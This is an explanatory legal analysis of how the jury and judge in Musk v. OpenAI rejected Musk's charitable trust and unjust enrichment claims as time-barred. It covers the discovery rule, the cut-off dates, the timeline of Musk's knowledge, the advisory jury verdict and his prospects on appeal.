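Local News Matters reported that the remedies hearing was still under way when the jury returned its verdict. The hearing did not resume, and Gonzalez Rogers never ruled on how much the defendants had gained, or on whether a court could remove OpenAI's leaders and undo its restructuring at a former donor's request.

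## Why the claims failed as too late

A limitations period is the time a plaintiff has to file a claim. Legislatures set these periods because documents disappear and memories fade, and because people who have heard no complaint for years should be able to get on with their business. A plaintiff who files even a day late loses, however strong his evidence, unless an exception applies.

Musk sued in 2024 over donations that ended in 2020 and a for-profit subsidiary that OpenAI announced in 2019. For his claims to be timely, he had to show either a more recent wrong or a good reason for not having noticed an old one, and he argued both.

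### Limitations periods and the discovery rule

The limitations period normally starts when the last element of the claim occurs, which for breach of trust is usually the breach itself. California's discovery rule delays the start until the plaintiff "discovers, or has reason to discover" the claim, in the words of *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions*, a 2013 California Supreme Court decision. Gonzalez Rogers took both rules from *Aryeh* in the January 2026 ruling (available on FindLaw).

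Suppose the treasurer of a sailing club steals from it in 2015 and falsifies the accounts. If a member first has reason to notice in 2020, a three-year period to sue ends in 2023. But if the bank sent the club a statement in 2016 listing the withdrawals, and nobody opened it, a court would probably count from 2016.

Even a little information can give someone "reason to discover" a wrong. *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026) quotes the judge's instruction that the jury decide whether Musk knew anything that "would have caused a reasonable person to suspect" the harm he claimed. A plaintiff who has grounds for suspicion must investigate, and the limitations period runs while he does.

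OpenAI had to show that the alleged harm occurred before the cut-off date. If OpenAI showed this, Musk had to show that he had no reason to suspect the harm by then and could not have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

### The three cut-off dates

The cut-off for each claim is the filing date minus the limitations period. Local News Matters reported the periods from the judge's 17 pages of instructions:

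| Claim | Date filed | Period | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust (OpenAI defendants) | 5 August 2024 | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment (OpenAI defendants) | 5 August 2024 | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | 14 November 2024 | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

Microsoft's cut-off date under the three-year limit is November 2021, later than OpenAI's, because Musk did not add Microsoft to the suit until November 2024. One sentence in the Local News Matters article gives the cut-off as November 2022, but this is an error. The article gives 2021 elsewhere, which matches the three-year period.

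MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) also gives August 2021 as the cutoff, and the instruction that Subburam discussed uses 5 August 2021. According to Exlitem, jurors only had to check yes or no on the verdict form for whether the statute of limitations barred each claim. They had to take the dates from the instructions.

Musk had two years to sue for unjust enrichment, rather than the three allowed for fraud, because his lawyers conceded in January that it was a quasi-contract claim. The shorter period probably made no difference, since he did not claim to have learned anything important between August 2021 and August 2022.

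Musk also lost about five months by withdrawing his first suit, filed on 29 February 2024, because a plaintiff who drops a case normally loses its filing date. If that date had still counted, the cut-off for the trust claim would have fallen at the end of February 2021, just before Microsoft's second investment. But Musk testified that he had no objection to that investment, so the earlier cut-off would not have helped him much.

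### What Musk knew and when

Most of the events in this table come from the January ruling. The last column shows when a three-year period starting from each event would have ended. Musk filed on 5 August 2024.

| Date | What happened | Three years ended |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Musk stopped his quarterly payments. He later testified that he had started to suspect that year that he was "being swindled". | August 2020 |
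| 31 August 2018 | Altman sent him a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP. Musk did not reply. | August 2021 |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sent him a draft of the announcement of OpenAI LP. Musk did not reply. | March 2022 |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announced the subsidiary. Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it. | March 2022 |
| July 2019 | Microsoft publicly announced its $1 billion investment. | July 2022 |
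| September 2020 | Musk made his last rent payment. He also wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". | September 2023 |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. | January 2026 |

Musk's claims are timely only if they date from the 2023 deal, but the earliest events are weaker evidence that he sued too late than they appear. OpenAI had no for-profit subsidiary in 2017, so Musk could suspect a plan, but nobody had yet broken the terms of a trust. His suspicion that year mattered more for the fraud claims, which he had dropped before the trial.

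The term sheet and the draft announcement are harder for Musk to explain. His failure to answer the emails doesn't help him, because the discovery rule covers what a reasonable person would have learned by reading them. At trial he admitted receiving a term sheet for the for-profit arm, which Subburam dates to 2019. He said it had not alarmed him because "if you've got a capped profit situation, it hasn't violated the nonprofit's goal".

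That answer helped Musk argue that the limitations period had not started in 2019, because if capped profits were acceptable, he had suffered no harm that year. But it also meant he could no longer say that OpenAI had hidden the for-profit from him.

Musk's public remarks in September 2020 hurt his case most. After reports that Microsoft had an exclusive license to GPT-3, he wrote, "This does seem like the opposite of open." He said openness was one of the two terms he had attached to his gifts, so this came close to publicly accusing OpenAI of breach, more than ten months before the cut-off for the trust claim. He also described OpenAI as "captured" by Microsoft, which made it difficult to argue that he had known nothing of Microsoft's part. Local News Matters reported that Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, repeatedly returned to that remark.

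Even if the jurors started the clock at the September 2020 remarks, Musk had until September 2023 to sue for breach of trust. That left him eight months to sue after the Microsoft deal that he said had alerted him to the breach, but he filed the federal case nineteen months after the deal. If they started the clock in 2019, the period had expired before the 2023 deal.

### Musk's case for late discovery

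Accounts differ slightly on when Musk said he had realized what was happening. The January ruling gives the date as 2023, when OpenAI announced the $10 billion deal. Law360 reported late 2022, and a FindLaw article also gives 2022, when OpenAI was valued at $20 billion. All of these dates fall after the three cut-offs, so the difference does not affect the result.

Musk had three explanations for not realizing sooner. One was that OpenAI had changed gradually, so no single step looked like a betrayal. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the for-profit to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, Daily Journal reported. In that comparison, a donor who saw the gift shop open would have no reason to expect the paintings to be sold.

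Musk also said that Altman had reassured him. In March 2019, Altman sent him the draft announcement and wrote that investors understood "they should never expect a profit". After Musk complained about the exclusive license in September 2020, Altman texted him that OpenAI was staying on its mission as a nonprofit, according to Musk's testimony. A reasonable person may drop a suspicion when someone he trusts gives him a good answer, but the text, as Musk described it, did not address the license.

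Musk's best explanation for the delay was that he did not know how much OpenAI had moved out of the nonprofit. Someone can know that a charity has a subsidiary without knowing that all the staff now work for the subsidiary. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer of nearly all of OpenAI's intellectual property, or about the details of the profit cap. Musk's lawyers called OpenAI's public disclosures "bare bones".

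But Musk could probably have found this out. Asking who employed the researchers would have been modest diligence for someone who had given $38 million. He was paying the rent on the offices where these employees worked, and he had Altman's phone number. His adviser Shivon Zilis had close ties to OpenAI, and Gonzalez Rogers also wrote that "those close to Musk received intel on OpenAI's plans".

Subburam considers Brockman's private notes perhaps the most powerful evidence on Musk's side. They could show that the reassurances of 2017 were insincere, but they are much weaker evidence of what Musk could have learned in 2019 and 2020, after OpenAI had announced the subsidiary and Microsoft its investment.

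### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI argued that Musk's regular donations had stopped in 2017, that the for-profit dated from 2019, and that he had heard about it from Altman before the public did. Law360 reported that the defendants also stressed that OpenAI had spent the donations years before the three-year cut-off. Before trial, OpenAI had argued that the unjust enrichment claim was too late even if the clock started at Musk's last payment, in September 2020. A two-year period from that date ended in September 2022 and a three-year period in September 2023, so the claim was late under either unless the discovery rule delayed the start of the period.

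The defendants had to be careful with this argument because they were telling the jury both that Musk should have known about his claims years earlier and that he had never had any. Local News Matters called it "an interesting dance". This is a normal defense, though, because a defendant may argue that he did nothing wrong and that, if he did, the plaintiff knew about it at the time.

Musk was in a more awkward position. The 2019 transfers were his clearest evidence that OpenAI had emptied the charity, but the more he relied on them, the earlier his claim appeared to have arisen. If he relied on the 2023 deal, which Molo called "a horse of a different color" before the jury, he had to explain why the transfers and the first two Microsoft investments had not already broken the terms.

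### Why the judge left timing to a jury

OpenAI had sought summary judgment on the ground that Musk's claims were too late. Gonzalez Rogers denied it in January 2026, at a stage when she had to read the evidence in Musk's favor. She quoted a 1982 Ninth Circuit decision, under which a party seeking summary judgment on when someone had notice of a fraud has "an extremely difficult burden".

The judge concluded that the record supported "competing narratives" and that a jury would have to choose between them. Musk was suspicious in 2017, but he kept giving, so in her view his suspicions did not settle when he discovered the wrong or whether he had relied on Altman and Brockman. For 2019, she weighed Altman's emails and the public announcements against what Altman had left out.

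That part of her ruling concerned the fraud and unjust enrichment claims. She listed only two grounds on which OpenAI had attacked the trust claim, Musk's standing and the lack of a specific trust purpose. The timing defense ended the trust claim, his main one, in May, but she had not analyzed whether that claim was too late in her January ruling, although the facts were the same.

### Whether the 2023 deal started a new period

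Daily Journal reported that Musk also argued the breach was not complete until the 2023 investment. If so, he had sued within two years of the breach and did not need the discovery rule.

*Aryeh* gives this argument some support. A copy shop owner who leased machines from Canon said it kept billing him for test copies its own technicians had made. He noticed the problem early but did not sue for years. The California Supreme Court held that each wrongful bill started its own limitations period, so he could sue over the recent bills but not the old ones. If OpenAI had a continuing duty to use trust property for Musk's purposes, a new misuse in 2023 could have started a new period, but Musk could have recovered only for what happened in 2023 or later.

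A later event does not start a new limitations period if it only carries out the consequences of an earlier wrong. OpenAI could argue that its technology had left the nonprofit in 2019, so the 2023 deal disposed of property that any trust had already lost. Musk's best answer is that the nonprofit still had a right to the profits left over after investors reached their caps, and the deal put at least another $60 billion ahead of the nonprofit's share.

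The 2023 investment had its own cap, which would rise by 20 percent a year, and the caps stayed in place until October 2025, after Musk had sued. Daily Journal incorrectly wrote that the 2023 investment removed the caps. If it had, the argument for a new breach would have been much stronger.

The instruction quoted by Subburam refers to "the claimed harm", as if there were only one. A juror who saw the 2023 deal as a separate wrong could still have answered that the trust claim was in time, but none of the nine did. The jurors did not have to give a reason on the form. They may have thought that the real change came in 2019, or that Musk's remarks in 2020 were decisive.

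### The verdict of 18 May

Three days before the verdict, *Jurors in Musk-OpenAI trial in US face tough call* (Swift, 2026) described timing as the threshold question for the jury. The six women and three men began deliberating on the morning of Monday 18 May and finished in under two hours. Wazzan, the damages expert, had been testifying at the remedies hearing for an hour when the clerk interrupted to tell Gonzalez Rogers that the jury had a verdict.

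The jurors unanimously answered "yes" to Question 1, on whether the trust claim was too late, and to Question 3, on whether the unjust enrichment claim was. They then had to skip the rest of the form, including OpenAI's defense of laches. Under laches, a judge can reject a claim because the plaintiff's unreasonable delay has harmed the defendant, even if the limitations period has not run out.

Some reports overstated what the jury found. Daily Journal wrote that the jurors had also ruled for Microsoft on timing, but they never reached the questions about Microsoft. As Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* explained, the aiding and abetting claim failed because the trust claim had failed. A finding that Musk sued OpenAI too late does not mean there was no breach that Microsoft could have assisted. Still, the result would very likely have been the same, because the cut-off for the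 claim against Microsoft was only three months later and Musk had publicly accused the company in 2020 of capturing OpenAI.

FindLaw's article on the verdict wrongly stated that the jury had concluded Musk knew before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit. The jurors did not give a date, and OpenAI's nonprofit still exists.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to Michigan Public. She added that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, which was why she had been prepared to dismiss the claims "on the spot". Law360 reported that she dismissed them orally and promised the parties a brief written ruling.

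### What the advisory jury's verdict counts for

The jury was advisory, so its verdict became final only when the judge adopted it as her own, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Such juries are rare. Shari Diamond, a Northwestern University law professor who studies juries, said one can make the outcome look more legitimate, but its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026).

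Under Rule 52 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge who uses an advisory jury must still find the facts herself and state her legal conclusions separately. The appeals court then reviews her findings, not the jury's answers.

When Gonzalez Rogers said that substantial evidence supported the jury, she used the language of a judge leaving a binding verdict in place. That is a lower standard than deciding for herself when Musk had reason to suspect a breach. If her written ruling only repeated the verdict, his lawyers could argue that nobody with the power to decide the question had done so. But an appeals court would normally send the case back for proper findings, and after her comments on 18 May there is little doubt she would find that Musk sued too late.

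The Philadelphia Inquirer reported Musk's complaint that the judge "simply used the jury as a fig leaf". The complaint is odd because his own lawyers had agreed to an advisory jury, and because the rules make the judge responsible for the decision whatever the jury finds.

### "Just on a calendar technicality"

Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits, "just on a calendar technicality", the Washington Examiner reported. He said there was no doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and added, "The only question is WHEN they did it!" In another post, quoted in *Musk loses OpenAI court battle*, he called the decision "a free license to loot charities" for anyone who could keep the looting quiet for a few years.

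OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, rejected the word "technicality", telling reporters outside the courthouse, "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one." He said the jury had found that Musk was sitting on his claims "to use them as a weapon" against a competitor. Microsoft said the facts and the timeline had "long been clear".

Musk is right that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. Molo also noted that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* described a limitations verdict as "a statement about timing, not purpose". James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, likewise told Local News Matters that timing decided the case.

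The complaint about a license to loot charities is legally mistaken, because the discovery rule keeps the limitations period from starting if a trustee hides his conduct well enough. Musk lost because he could not persuade the jurors that OpenAI had hidden the change from him. The state also had a longer deadline than Musk. Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so the state still had years left to sue over the 2019 transfers.

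Savitt was right that the verdict involved more than dates. The jurors had to decide what Musk had known and what he should have suspected, and Musk was the main witness on both. But Savitt went too far in what he said about Musk's motive, which the timing questions did not cover, since a claim can be late whatever the reason for the delay. He was also wrong to say the jury had established that OpenAI was a "mission-driven organization". According to Local News Matters, Savitt himself said his clients were pleased with the decision although it left open whether they had stayed true to their mission.

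### The appeal

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports only this announcement, though its headline suggests he had already appealed.

Musk could not appeal immediately because a federal appeals court usually waits until the trial judge has disposed of every claim in a case, and the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. Rule 54(b) allows a judge to enter final judgment on some claims early if there is no good reason to wait. Molo said he expected to ask for permission to appeal before the rest of the case was over. When Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator on 1 July 2026, she limited the mediation to matters that had not reached final judgment, which suggests she regarded the trial claims as finished. The Ninth Circuit often takes more than a year to decide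 an appeal, and it had issued no reported ruling by early December 2026.

Appeals judges accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, even if they would have weighed the evidence differently. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Gonzalez Rogers had suggested Musk might struggle on appeal because when the time limit for suing ran out was a question of fact.

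In January the judge found genuine disputes of fact, which was enough to keep Musk's claims alive before trial. Now that the trial is over, the same conflicting evidence is a reason to leave the result alone, because a finding is rarely clearly wrong when there is good evidence on both sides. Subburam is more hopeful for Musk, and points to the disputes the judge found. He also used an AI-assisted process to draft a motion for each side and thought that both "read strong".

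Musk could also challenge the jury instructions. The Ninth Circuit decides for itself whether an instruction stated the law correctly, gives the trial judge more latitude over wording, and ignores errors that did not affect the verdict. It applied these rules in Musk's favor after Glen Littleton, a Tesla investor, sued him over tweets about taking the company private and lost at trial. Littleton argued on appeal that parts of the instructions had confused the jury and made his case harder to prove. The Ninth Circuit (2024) disagreed, although it conceded that the sentences he objected to might have fitted better elsewhere in the instructions.

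Challenges to jury instructions are even weaker when the jury was only advisory, because the judge's own findings decide the case. An error in the instructions would matter mainly if she had made the same legal mistake herself. Musk's most promising issue on appeal is therefore the status of the 2023 deal. Whether a trustee's new transaction can start a new limitations period is a question of law, so the appeals judges would owe her no deference on it. Musk would still have to show that his lawyers raised the point properly at trial, and that the deal was a new breach and not just a larger version of arrangements he had accepted in 2019 and 2021.
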